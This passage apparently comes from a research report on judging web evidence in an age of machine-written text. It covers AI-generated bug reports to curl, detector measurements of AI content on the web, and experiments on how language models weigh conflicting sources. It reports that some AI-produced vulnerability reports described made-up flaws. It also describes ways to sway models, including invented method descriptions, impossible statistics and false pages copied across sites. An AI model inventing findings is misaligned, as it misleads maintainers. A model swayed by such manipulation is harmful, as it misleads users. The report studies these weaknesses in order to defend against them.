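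Editors cannot use the reversal directly, because submissions aren't labelled by AI use. An editor who doesn't know which papers used AI learns little from a complex style, since it is a good sign in some papers and a bad sign in others. The data also end in June 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then.

### Vulnerability reports to the curl project

An employer who overlooks a good application can usually hire someone else, but a software project that ignores a true report of a security flaw leaves its users open to attack, so someone has to check every report. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that has perhaps thirty billion installations. He has described the strain of checking these reports in blog posts such as *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se).

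The curl project started paying rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities in 2019. According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl bug-bounty stats*, 73 of the first 477 reports were real, or about 15%. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, so the security team had to assess more than twenty reports to find one real flaw, up from six or seven. Many of the invalid reports were what Stenberg calls AI slop, describing flaws that a language model had made up. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that he blamed the rewards, which went up to $10,000 for a critical flaw.

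The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. In signaling theory terms, this reduced what a reporter could gain by being believed. People had also suggested charging a fee for each report, but Stenberg objected, partly because it would deter some people with genuine findings. Honest and dishonest reporters would also have paid the same fee, so paying it would have been little evidence of honesty.

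From about March 2026, the reports became more frequent and much better. By May, more than one arrived each day, double the 2025 rate. In autumn posts, including *curl on OSS-Scanner* on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg writes that AI had played a part in all of the hundreds of recent reports, but that made-up flaws had practically disappeared. Better models and the end of the rewards may both have helped, but his account doesn't show how much each contributed.

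The team cannot use length to decide which reports matter, because every report now runs to hundreds of lines, however minor the problem. A reproducer, which is a program or set of steps that triggers the flaw, is much more useful. Reproducers used to be difficult to make and now take a prompt or two. They are still good evidence because a maintainer can run them, and a language model that invents a crash can't write a program that causes it.

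Even when a report includes a working reproducer, the maintainers must still judge whether the bug is a security risk. On 5 November 2026, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided that three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The project had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, which partly explains why so few were confirmed.

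The same service also found one of the worst curl flaws in a long time. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. If the team had rejected every report that involved AI, it would have missed this one.

Accurate reports also take time to check. The curl project refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest, as announced in daniel.haxx.se's *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Since late October it has handled less serious flaws in public, partly so that outsiders can help assess them. Other projects may have had an easier time. Figures from HackerOne, the platform that received the reports, showed a sharp rise at curl in 2025 but flat or slightly falling numbers at comparable projects that also paid rewards.

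### What relying on reputation does to newcomers

When proposals became less informative, employers on Freelancer.com paid more attention to workers' histories. Cui and colleagues found that the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the platform calculates from past jobs and reviews, grew by 22% after the tool's launch, while the link with final offers did not change. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the value of a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation rose from about $28 to $46. Part of that rise could have come from the platform listing workers with high reputations first. The average job drew 63 applications after ChatGPT, up from 29, so employers had more reason to stop near the top of the list.

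The shift made sense for employers, because reputation still predicted five-star results when tailoring no longer did. But reputation can't help them choose among newcomers. In Galdin and Silbert's post-ChatGPT sample, 84% of workers had never won a job on the platform when they applied. A capable newcomer could once stand out by writing a careful proposal. That now works less well, so the main option left is to bid low, and newcomers who don't win a first job can't build a record. Neither study measured how newcomers' chances changed, so the size of this harm is unknown.

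Reputation also replaces little of the lost information. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and everything else employers could see, apart from the bid and the proposal, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability between workers. That figure depends on their model, which estimates workers' ability from the effort they put into their proposals.

In science, Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors and referees to rely more on an author's pedigree and institution, though they did not measure whether this has happened. The largest gains in output, close to 90% in biology and the social sciences, went to authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. Judging papers by the complexity of their English put many of these authors at a disadvantage, and judging them by a university's fame could do the same. A university's name is also weaker evidence than an author's own track record,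 because it partly reflects other people's work.

Stenberg wrote in February 2026 that curl might eventually need to consider reporters' reputations too. A reproducer avoids that need because it works as well from a first-time reporter as from a veteran. Readers who can test a claim directly need the sender's reputation mainly to decide which claims to test first. Even then, they should reserve some time for unknown senders, or nobody new will be able to earn a reputation.

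### How far the findings apply to web pages

Employers wanted to know who would do good work, and editors wanted to know which research was sound. Neither was mainly checking whether a text was authentic. A worker who sends a machine-written proposal is usually still the person named on the account, with a real offer to do the job. The hiring and publishing data therefore show that a cue becomes less informative when everyone can produce it with little effort. The same should be true of detail on web pages, but the data don't show how much less informative that detail becomes, so it would be a mistake to discount detailed web pages by the 52% from Freelancer.com.

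The loss could well be larger on the web. Even before ChatGPT, a tailored proposal took a minute or two to write, while a long forged report could take weeks, so language models have removed a much bigger obstacle for the forger. Freelancer.com also limits each worker's monthly bids and collects ratings after each job, whereas anyone can put up an anonymous website without such limits or ratings. An AI system that relies on track records instead will do reasonably well with established sites, but it will struggle to tell whether a new site belongs to a local eyewitness or a forger.

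Employers also adjusted quickly. Even those new to hiring on the platform gave tailoring less weight within months, perhaps because they had heard about ChatGPT or noticed how many polished applications they were getting. A quality filter does not respond to such signs, and its criteria stay the same until its developers change them.

The curl reports are the closest match to web pages, because they are factual claims, often from strangers, and some are false. But few web pages come with anything like a reproducer, the code or steps that trigger a reported bug. The share of reports that curl confirmed fell from about 15% to below 5% in 2025, then rose above 11% in 2026, although the reports were still long, detailed and largely written by language models. A fixed discount for such text that was right in 2025 would have been too large a year later.

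## Measurements of machine-written text on the web

If length and detail no longer separate genuine pages from fakes, an AI system could try to recognise machine-written pages and trust them less. That would help only if detection works on individual pages and machine-written pages are less accurate. Researchers have tested both conditions and measured how common such pages are.

### How AI-text detectors work

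An AI-text detector is a program that estimates from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it. Developers build some detectors by labeling texts that people wrote and texts that a language model generated or edited, then training a model to predict the labels. The company Pangram sells one such detector and has released a smaller free version, Open Pangram.

Binoculars, another free detector, needs no labelled examples. It relies on the tendency of language models to choose likely words. A model measures how surprising each token is, given the tokens before it. Machine-written text is usually unsurprising, but an odd subject can make it look surprising. Binoculars therefore divides this measure by a second one, which compares the predictions of two related models to indicate how much surprise to expect from such a text. A low ratio suggests machine writing. The method goes wrong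 on text that the models memorised in training. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used Binoculars to classify websites archived in 2014, and the false positives included a site that hosts the Bible.

### About a quarter of web pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots of the web, dated January 2019 to August 2026. The snapshots come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive of public pages is a major source of training data. The sample includes only pages with at least 500 characters of text. Common Crawl can't reach pages behind logins, so the results leave out most social media.

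Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on every page that contained English, then corrected for the detectors' errors. The web contained very little machine-written text before 2022, so nearly every flag on a page from those years is a false alarm. Collections of known machine-written texts showed how many such texts the detectors miss. The basic correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate),

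where sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages that the detector flags. If a detector flags 30% of pages, with a false-positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 70%, the true share is 25/65, or 38%. The full model combines both detectors and lets their error rates vary, for example by language.

It puts the share of pages with machine-written text at about 24% in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It differs widely between kinds of pages:

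| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with machine-written text |
|---|---|
| Best-linked tier of sites | 11.6% |
| Least-linked tier of sites | 27.5% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The tiers come from PageRank, which scores a site by how many other sites link to it and how high those sites' own scores are. The best-linked tier has about 900 domains, including those of the Internet Archive, the European Union and the Financial Times. The two least-linked tiers hold 99% of domains, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. These two tiers account for 79% of the growth since December 2021.

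Long pages are about twice as likely as short ones to contain machine-written text, so length may now be evidence against human authorship. This comparison assumes that the detectors catch the same share of it at every length. If they miss more on short pages, the real difference is smaller.

The model's 95% interval for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. Binoculars did hardly better than chance on real web pages, so the result depends mainly on Open Pangram. In tests, Open Pangram caught only 36% of non-English machine-written text, so the figure for non-English pages relies on a large correction.

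### Why other studies report different shares

Studies of new pages find higher shares of machine-written text than studies that include older pages, because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Graphite, an agency that helps companies attract search traffic, reports in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that about half of new English articles were mainly machine-written in early 2026. It included only pages with a publication date and a hidden label that identifies them as articles, and counted an article if detectors classified most of its text as AI-written or AI-assisted. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) called that line fuzzy, since people also use AI for outlines and edits. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, took one page per site from the Internet Archive and found that about 35% of new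 English websites were machine-written or machine-assisted by mid-2025.

Graphite's estimate of the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the growth of machine-written text sped up. A constant share of new articles would still raise the total, but it would not by itself explain faster growth. Machine-written text may therefore be spreading mostly through pages that Graphite excluded, such as small companies' websites.

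He and Govindan checked 15 pages per site and found that 20.9% of the sites Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 were mostly machine-written. They call this a lower bound because their detector, Binoculars, misses text from the newest models. The figure also excludes sites with only a few machine-written pages.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports the lowest figure, with 10% of English pages from July 2026 flagged as written with AI. The share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date.

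Pew's 10% is hard to reconcile with the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages a month later, because both studies used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. Pew did not correct for the detector's errors, but if its version caught 72% of machine-written pages, as Open Pangram did in one of Visokay and colleagues' tests, a correction would raise 10% only to about 13%. For both figures to be right about the same pages, Pew's version would have to miss about 70% of machine-written pages.

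Part of the gap probably comes from the cut-off score. Pew flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues' setting flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. The two teams also selected and extracted text differently. The share of machine-written text is therefore much less certain than the upward trend. Both studies find steady growth, with the highest shares on .com and the lowest on .edu and .gov.

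### How much a flag proves about one page

Researchers can correct an average for a detector's errors, but those errors remain a problem when a system judges a single page. A hypothetical detector might flag 90% of machine-written pages (its sensitivity) and correctly pass 98% of human-written ones (its specificity). If 240 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, matching the overall share of 24%, the detector flags 216 of them and wrongly flags 15 of the 760 human-written pages, so a flagged page has a 93% chance of being machine-written. In the best-linked tier, where 116 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, it flags 104 of them and 18 human-written pages, and the chance falls to 86%.

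Existing free detectors do worse. Open Pangram had a false-positive rate of 3.4% on English .gov pages from before 2022. If it catches 72% of machine-written pages and 5.8% of pages are machine-written, a flagged .gov page has only about a 57% chance of being machine-written. The false-positive rate was 28.5% on pages that combine English with another language, so a penalty for flagged pages would fall heavily on bilingual sites.

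Pangram's commercial detector is much more reliable. Visokay and colleagues ran it on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. Graphite measured a false-positive rate of 1.8% for Pangram on articles dated before ChatGPT's release, but it relied on the pages' own dates, and some of those pages may contain later machine-written text. A flag from a detector this accurate is good evidence that a model was involved, but weaker evidence of how much the model did. In a test on texts written jointly by people and models, Pangram's detectors flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which the model had written less than a quarter of the words.

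Newer models also make detection harder. In September 2026, He and Govindan generated 67 websites with an updated tool from Wix, and their method missed all of them. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified 1,320 pages, half from the new Wix sites and half from 2014. But running it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. A company could afford Pangram for the few pages behind an answer, but hardly for the billions that go through a quality filter.

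On average, people do little better than chance at telling AI content from human work. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of this from 2025 and 2026 and found that text was the hardest kind of content to judge. Only 2 of 24 results on text were clearly above 50%. Some small groups did far better, including two assessors of applications to a physical therapy course, who spotted 97% and 99% of machine-written statements. But Ramos based the margins of error on the number of people in each study rather than the number of texts they judged, so small groups rarely counted as clearly above chance even when they did well. Warning people can help. In one study, 85% of participants who were told they might be chatting with an AI recognised it, compared with 52% of those who were not told.

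### Whether machine-written text is less accurate

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked 100 newspaper articles that a detector had classed as AI-generated and 100 that it had classed as human. They found at least one made-up claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Some of the difference may come from the newspapers themselves, since AI use was concentrated in small local outlets, which may have fewer editors to catch mistakes.

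Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new Wikipedia editors, ran an AI-text detector on 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022, and the detector flagged 178. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, staff spent a month checking the flagged articles. Only 7% cited sources that didn't exist, but more than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that they cited real and relevant sources that did not contain the information. A reader who only checked that the references existed would have missed this second problem. Staff did not check a comparison group of human-written articles, which also contain bad citations. A claim that is missing from its cited source can also still be true.

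Dolezal and colleagues looked for the same effect across the web and didn't find it. A language model picked out up to five factual claims per page, and 50 paid annotators searched for evidence on each claim. Months with more machine-written text did not have a higher share of refuted claims. The correlation was −0.19 and not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that machine-written pages are as accurate as others. Each annotator covered five pages, so the study checked at most 250 pages over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. It compared months with one another, not machine-written pages with human ones. It also did not count a claim as an error when annotators found no evidence either way, although many fabrications are of that kind.

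In at least one setting, reviewing scientific papers, people made more factual errors than language models. Human reviews in *Sem-Detect* (2026) contained an average of 0.32 errors, while the models' reviews contained between 0.03 and 0.17. The models may have made fewer errors because their comments were more superficial and safer. Machine-written text may therefore be riskiest where it supplies specific facts, such as quotations, figures and citations, that nobody gave the model or checked afterwards.

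The results from newspapers and Wikipedia also concern text from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may make fewer such errors.

### The case against penalising machine-written text

Even in the newspaper sample, checkers found no made-up claims in 59% of the articles classed as AI-generated. A general penalty would lower trust in those articles too. It would also affect people who know their subject but need help with writing. Dolezal and colleagues mention non-native speakers, people with limited literacy and readers of languages into which few texts are translated. Visokay and colleagues say they used AI tools to edit their own paper for readability, so it contains machine-written text by their definition.

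Since March 2026, English Wikipedia has banned text from chatbots but allowed AI-assisted translation and minor copyediting, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia*. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that after translators from an organisation called OKA made mistakes, editors chose to block individuals who receive four warnings in six months for content that fails verification, rather than ban the organisation's method.

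Wiki Education treats a flag as a reason to check the text. Its staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the participant to quote the source passage that supports each claim. The text may be restored if the participant can do so. An assistant could similarly check claims against the cited pages, which would also catch errors in human-written text. A quality filter that scores each page separately can't compare a page with its sources.

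### Links as a cue

A site's position in the web's link network is easier to measure than authorship. Pages in the least-linked tier are 2.4 times as likely to contain machine-written text as pages in the best-linked tier, and the difference hardly changes when Visokay and colleagues compare pages with the same mix of languages, lengths and domain endings. Still, nearly three-quarters of the pages in the least-linked tier show no machine involvement. A system that ignored that tier would lose most of what small businesses, clubs and local organisations publish about themselves, which is often the only first-hand source on a local matter.

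Visokay and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their tiers can't show whether well-linked sites are more often right. They also gave each page the rank of its whole domain, so on a platform that lets anyone publish, an anonymous post would have the same rank as an announcement from the platform's owner.

Links to a site can also outlast the organisation that earned them. The address CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos. In Bing's search results, He and Govindan found 1,669 mostly machine-written sites whose addresses were in use before 2023. About a third of these addresses had been abandoned or nearly empty before their new owners filled them. Site owners can also buy links. One group of 32 machine-written sites carried no advertisements but linked to sites in a Russian network whose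 customers pay for links to raise their search rankings.

Bing ranked mostly machine-written sites almost as high as other sites, with a median rank of 12 compared with 11. Of 10,000 how-to searches, 44% returned at least one mostly machine-written site in the top ten. Graphite says that machine-written articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT, so search engines may differ. An assistant that gets its pages from a search engine can't assume that the engine has screened them.

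Several of these sites may also belong to one owner. The researchers He and Govindan traced 18 of them, on topics such as recipes and home life, to a single advertising account. The 18 sites had published over 290,000 posts in total, and each site credited all its posts to one invented author. An assistant that finds the same claim on five of these sites may have five pages from one publisher, so it should not count them as five independent reports.

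## Experiments on models given conflicting texts

To learn how a language model handles pages that disagree, researchers put conflicting texts into its input and record which answer it gives. If they change a single feature of one text, such as its references or the name of its source, they can measure how much that feature affects the answer.

### Early tests of relevance, references and dates

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran an early experiment of this kind with real web pages. They had GPT-4 write disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. From each page they kept the most relevant passage, up to 512 tokens long. They then gave a model one passage supporting yes and one supporting no, without web addresses or dates, and asked it to answer using only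 those texts. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that the passage supported.

Wan and colleagues then had another model edit the passages and measured how the win rates changed. Adding scientific references, extra information or a more neutral tone made no difference or lowered the win rate. The win rate rose substantially when the model added an opening line saying the text was about the question. Relevance helps a system choose what to read, but it is not evidence that a passage is true, and a forger can add such a line in seconds.

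The five models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, also rated how convincing each passage was. These ratings poorly predicted which passages the models' answers would agree with.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*, tested some of the information that Wan and colleagues left out. They gave models two conflicting web pages and swapped their publication dates, named sources or visual designs. Swapping the dates changed most models' answers, while swapping the sources hardly did. The design strongly affected Claude 3. These models are long outdated, but a false date would have helped a deceiver more than a false source.

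### What a description of method adds

More recent models respond strongly to one effort cue, a description of how someone arrived at a figure. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, and the open models Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. In each trial, the model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same number, then had to give its own single estimate.

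In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know what share of a company's customers stay with it. A senior partner, a bank, a business customer and the firm's own analyst each give a figure. The other two scenarios were about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease. Pradhan and Goley wrote the analyst's message in six versions:

| Version | What the analyst adds to an estimate of 75% |
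|---|---|
| Bare claim | Nothing except that it comes from the analyst's own model |
| Suitable method | 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts and a standard statistical correction |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | The same method and a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | The same method and a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% |
| Unsuitable method | Technical terms that don't fit the task |
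| Unsuitable method with statistics | The same terms and a number that measures how well the model fits |

A 95% confidence interval gives a margin of error for an estimate from limited data. With 2,400 accounts and a rate of 75%, the usual formula gives a margin of

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points on either side. A margin of 0.03 points would take about eight million accounts.

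Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index:

SPI = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources).

Suppose the analyst's estimate is 75% and the other three are 45%, 48% and 45%, which average 46%. If the model answers 65%, the index is (65 − 46)/(75 − 46) = 19/29, or about 0.66. The index is 0 when the model's answer equals the average of the other three and 1 when it equals the analyst's estimate.

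When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding a suitable method with valid statistics to the bare claim raised the index by 0.445 on average. In the example, that would move the model's estimate by about 13 percentage points. In the customer scenario, the addition lengthened the analyst's message from only 12 words to 25. When asked to name the most credible source in that scenario, Sonnet chose the analyst in 1% of trials with the bare claim and 98% with the longer message.

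Pradhan and Goley consider it reasonable to give weight to a sound method. That is reasonable if the analysis took place, but the models could not check whether it had, and a forger can write 13 extra words as easily as an analyst can. By contrast, disclosing a conflict of interest changed the index by only 0.018 on average, even though a source's interests matter more when detail is easy to fake.

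Technical language describing an unsuitable method gave the analyst hardly more influence over the models than a bare claim. This offers limited protection, because a forger can ask a language model for a method that suits the subject.

### Impossible statistics

Adding valid statistics to the method increased the analyst's influence further, and adding impossible statistics increased it by about 74% as much. For example, if valid statistics raised the index from 0.40 to 0.50, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.47.

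The models could often find the flaws when they saw only the analyst's claim and were told to review its statistics. They named the exact problem with the customer interval in 95% to 100% of reviews. In the disease scenario, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, although measurements this noisy can't correlate above about 0.75. Five models caught that flaw in 75% to 96% of reviews, or slightly more, while GPT-5.4 caught it in 20%.

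The advertising scenario was the exception, since no model found its flaw in more than 23% of reviews. The analyst compared seven regions that saw the adverts with seven that did not, and reported a p-value of 0.00003. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if the adverts did nothing. The reported value is impossible because there are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. All six models also criticised every valid claim, so we can learn little from these reviews about whether a model can recognise sound statistics.

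The average of 74% combines three very different results. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, including trials in which other sources agreed with the analyst. In the customer scenario, where the flaw was easiest to see, Opus gave the analyst a 60% share whether the analyst reported the impossible interval or no statistics. The shares for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 were also nearly the same in both cases. Opus named the analyst as the most credible source less often with the impossible interval (52%) than without statistics (94%). These models therefore took some account of the flaw.

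In the advertising scenario, the impossible figure influenced the models as much as a valid one did, but the models mostly lacked the knowledge to reject it. The disease scenario is the best evidence that a model can have the knowledge and not use it. Opus caught the flaw in 96% of separate reviews, yet in the chat the analyst's share of influence was higher with the impossible correlation (84%) than with the valid one (75%).

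The models' written reasoning shows the same problem. In the customer scenario, five models questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of trials, but still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of those trials. In one trial, Sonnet called the interval unrealistically precise but still estimated 52% to 55%, close to the analyst's 49%, although the other sources averaged about 82%.

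### Warnings that also lower trust in valid figures

Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions for getting the model to check its sources. The first, a general request to think critically, made no meaningful difference. The second told the model to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and to flag any that were not. The third was a checklist of the kinds of flaw used in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample. They call the checklist unrealistic because its author had to know the flaws in advance.

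The table shows the index when the analyst disagreed with everyone else:

| Model | Impossible: no warning | Impossible: told to verify | Impossible: checklist | Valid: no warning | Valid: told to verify | Valid: checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
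| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

An instruction to verify lowered the weight that all six models gave to valid statistics, and for Sonnet the drop was slightly larger for valid statistics than for impossible ones. The checklist lowered the weight of both kinds for Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4, but raised it for Qwen and OLMo. Pradhan and Goley call the result blanket scepticism, because no instruction lowered the weight of impossible statistics without affecting the weight of valid ones.

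That description is too harsh for some of the results. Without a warning, the gap between valid and impossible figures was at most 0.10 in any model. With the checklist, the gap grew in all six models, to between 0.11 and 0.28. GPT-5.4 did best, losing 0.22 on impossible figures and only 0.04 on valid ones. Specific checks can help a model tell good figures from bad, but they may also make it give too little weight to sound evidence.

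Lowering the weight of honest sources does the most harm where most sources are honest. Suppose 95 of 100 detailed sources report valid statistics and five report impossible ones. Sonnet's checklist would take 0.30 off the weight of each of the 95 and 0.45 off each of the five. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the five could do. The experiment can't settle this, because it has no true retention rate to compare the models' estimates with.

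### What probes found inside two models

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, which it recalculates in each of its layers. A probe is a small program trained to identify from these numbers which version of a text the model has read. Pradhan and Goley trained probes on one scenario and tested them on another. A probe that still works on the second scenario is probably detecting something more general than particular words.

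The experiment used probes on Qwen and OLMo. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks two texts of different kinds correctly, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes for suitable versus unsuitable methods scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Probes for valid versus impossible statistics scored only 0.52 and 0.56, but the statistics scores were 0.87 and 0.88 when the models read the analyst's claim without the rest of the chat. The models therefore seem to have a general signal for whether a method fits its subject, but no usable general signal for bad statistics once the claim is part of a discussion.

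The higher scores need some caution because they count a consistently wrong probe as a success, since reversing its answers would make it right. This happened in most of the comparisons with the disease scenario. A probe can also miss information that is present in another form. A probe trained and tested on the customer scenario scored 0.995 in OLMo even with the full chat, though it may only have detected the extra decimal places.

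A probe can find information in a model's internal numbers that the model doesn't use. To test whether models use an analyst's description of a method, Pradhan and Goley scrambled the numbers representing that description and then restored them one layer at a time. In Qwen, the description strongly affected the answer when no other source agreed with the analyst, but hardly affected it when most did. Valid and impossible statistics had almost the same effect. An invented method can therefore change an answer most when the claim it supports contradicts every other source, which is when checking the method would be most useful.

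### Source names and repeated text

Seniority made no difference to the analyst's influence in these chats, but other experiments have found that the type of source matters. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of tables about people, buildings and companies, all invented so that no model could know the facts beforehand. The tables in each pair disagreed about one detail, such as a person's profession. Each model first chose between the two answers with no source given, then chose again with each table attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user.

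Schuster and colleagues measured how much the sources changed the probability a model gave an answer. If a model gives an answer a probability of 50% without sources and 62% when an agency supports it and a social media user contradicts it, the model prefers the agency by 12 percentage points. Overall, the models ranked government above newspapers and newspapers above individuals. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but academic titles had only a weak effect.

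This ranking may be a sensible starting point once an assistant has confirmed where a page came from, but the models had no information about these agencies except their names.

With real news sites, models were poor at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what share of Americans held some view in 1973. They then told the model that a named site had given a particular figure and asked again. The 132 sites had reliability scores based on several existing ratings. In nearly 670,000 trials, the models changed their answers about as much for unreliable sites as for reliable ones. A site's popularity had about twice the influence of its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards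 accurate figures, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

A model can therefore rank newspapers above strangers and still fail to distinguish a careful newspaper from a careless one. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that simple instructions, such as asking the model to rate the source's reliability first, improved its use of sources, a more hopeful result than the one for statistical warnings. But a single rating can't fit every subject, because a source's credibility depends on the claim. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) also draws this limit from their work.

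Repetition could reverse the preference for government. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against a conflicting table from social media, and presented the social media side in three ways:

| Social media side | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |
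| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

The second row adds no source, yet it shifted the models' preferences almost as much as the first. In the third row, two people support the claim but the text appears only once, and the models mostly kept their preference for government. The models responded mainly to repeated text, not to the number of people supporting the claim. Someone could exploit this by copying a false page to several sites.

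Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore retrained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models. They trained it to give the same answers the original model gave without repetition, whether or not one of the tables appeared twice. The sources were newspapers and private persons in training, and government agencies and social media users in testing, with an added instruction to consider credibility.

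In the comparison between a repeated, unsourced table and a government agency's table, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. In the comparison between government and social media, the effect fell by 78.3%.

Nobody has shown that this training works on larger models or on ordinary web pages, where copies are rarely identical. It could also overcorrect. After the training, the model treated two users with separate tables more like two users above one table. That is right if one user copied the other but wrong if each saw the facts independently, and the invented tables don't show which happened.

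### Recognising a better source without using it

One could describe a source's reliability directly instead of relying on its name. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports a test in which a source suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the prompt described that source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table shows how often models from four families adopted the wrong answer:

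| Model family | Source described as 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

The Claude and Gemma models responded to the stated reliability, but the GPT and Qwen models hardly did. Following a wrong source less often is not always better, since a source that is right nine times out of ten deserves some weight even when it is wrong. But the Qwen model followed a source with a stated accuracy of 20% as often as one with 90%, and the same rate can't be appropriate for both.

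Bayes' rule gives the correct response in a simple case. Suppose a question has four options, and a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks each wrong option equally often. The likelihood ratio between the option it suggests and any other option is

r / ((1 − r)/3).

At r = 70% the ratio is 7, and at 25% it is 1, so the suggestion is uninformative. Below 25%, the suggestion should make the reader less confident in that answer. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found that two small models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, moved towards the suggested answer even when told that its source was accurate 25% or 0% of the time. Explicit warnings not to trust a source weakened the effect but did not remove it. The models correctly handled direct statements that a given answer was wrong.

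These tests don't show whether the models misunderstood the reliability figures or understood them and failed to use them. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, separated the two possibilities. In their invented scenarios, two observers disagree about something, such as where an object is. Checks had confirmed seven of one observer's eight earlier reports and four of the other's eight. In separate requests, the model had to identify the observer with the better record and choose between the two claims.

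They then exchanged the records and kept the current reports the same. If the observers support claims A and B, the effect of the swap is

share choosing B when B's observer has the better record − share choosing B when A's observer has it.

The main results come from 300 closely matched scenarios:

| Model | Recognised the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
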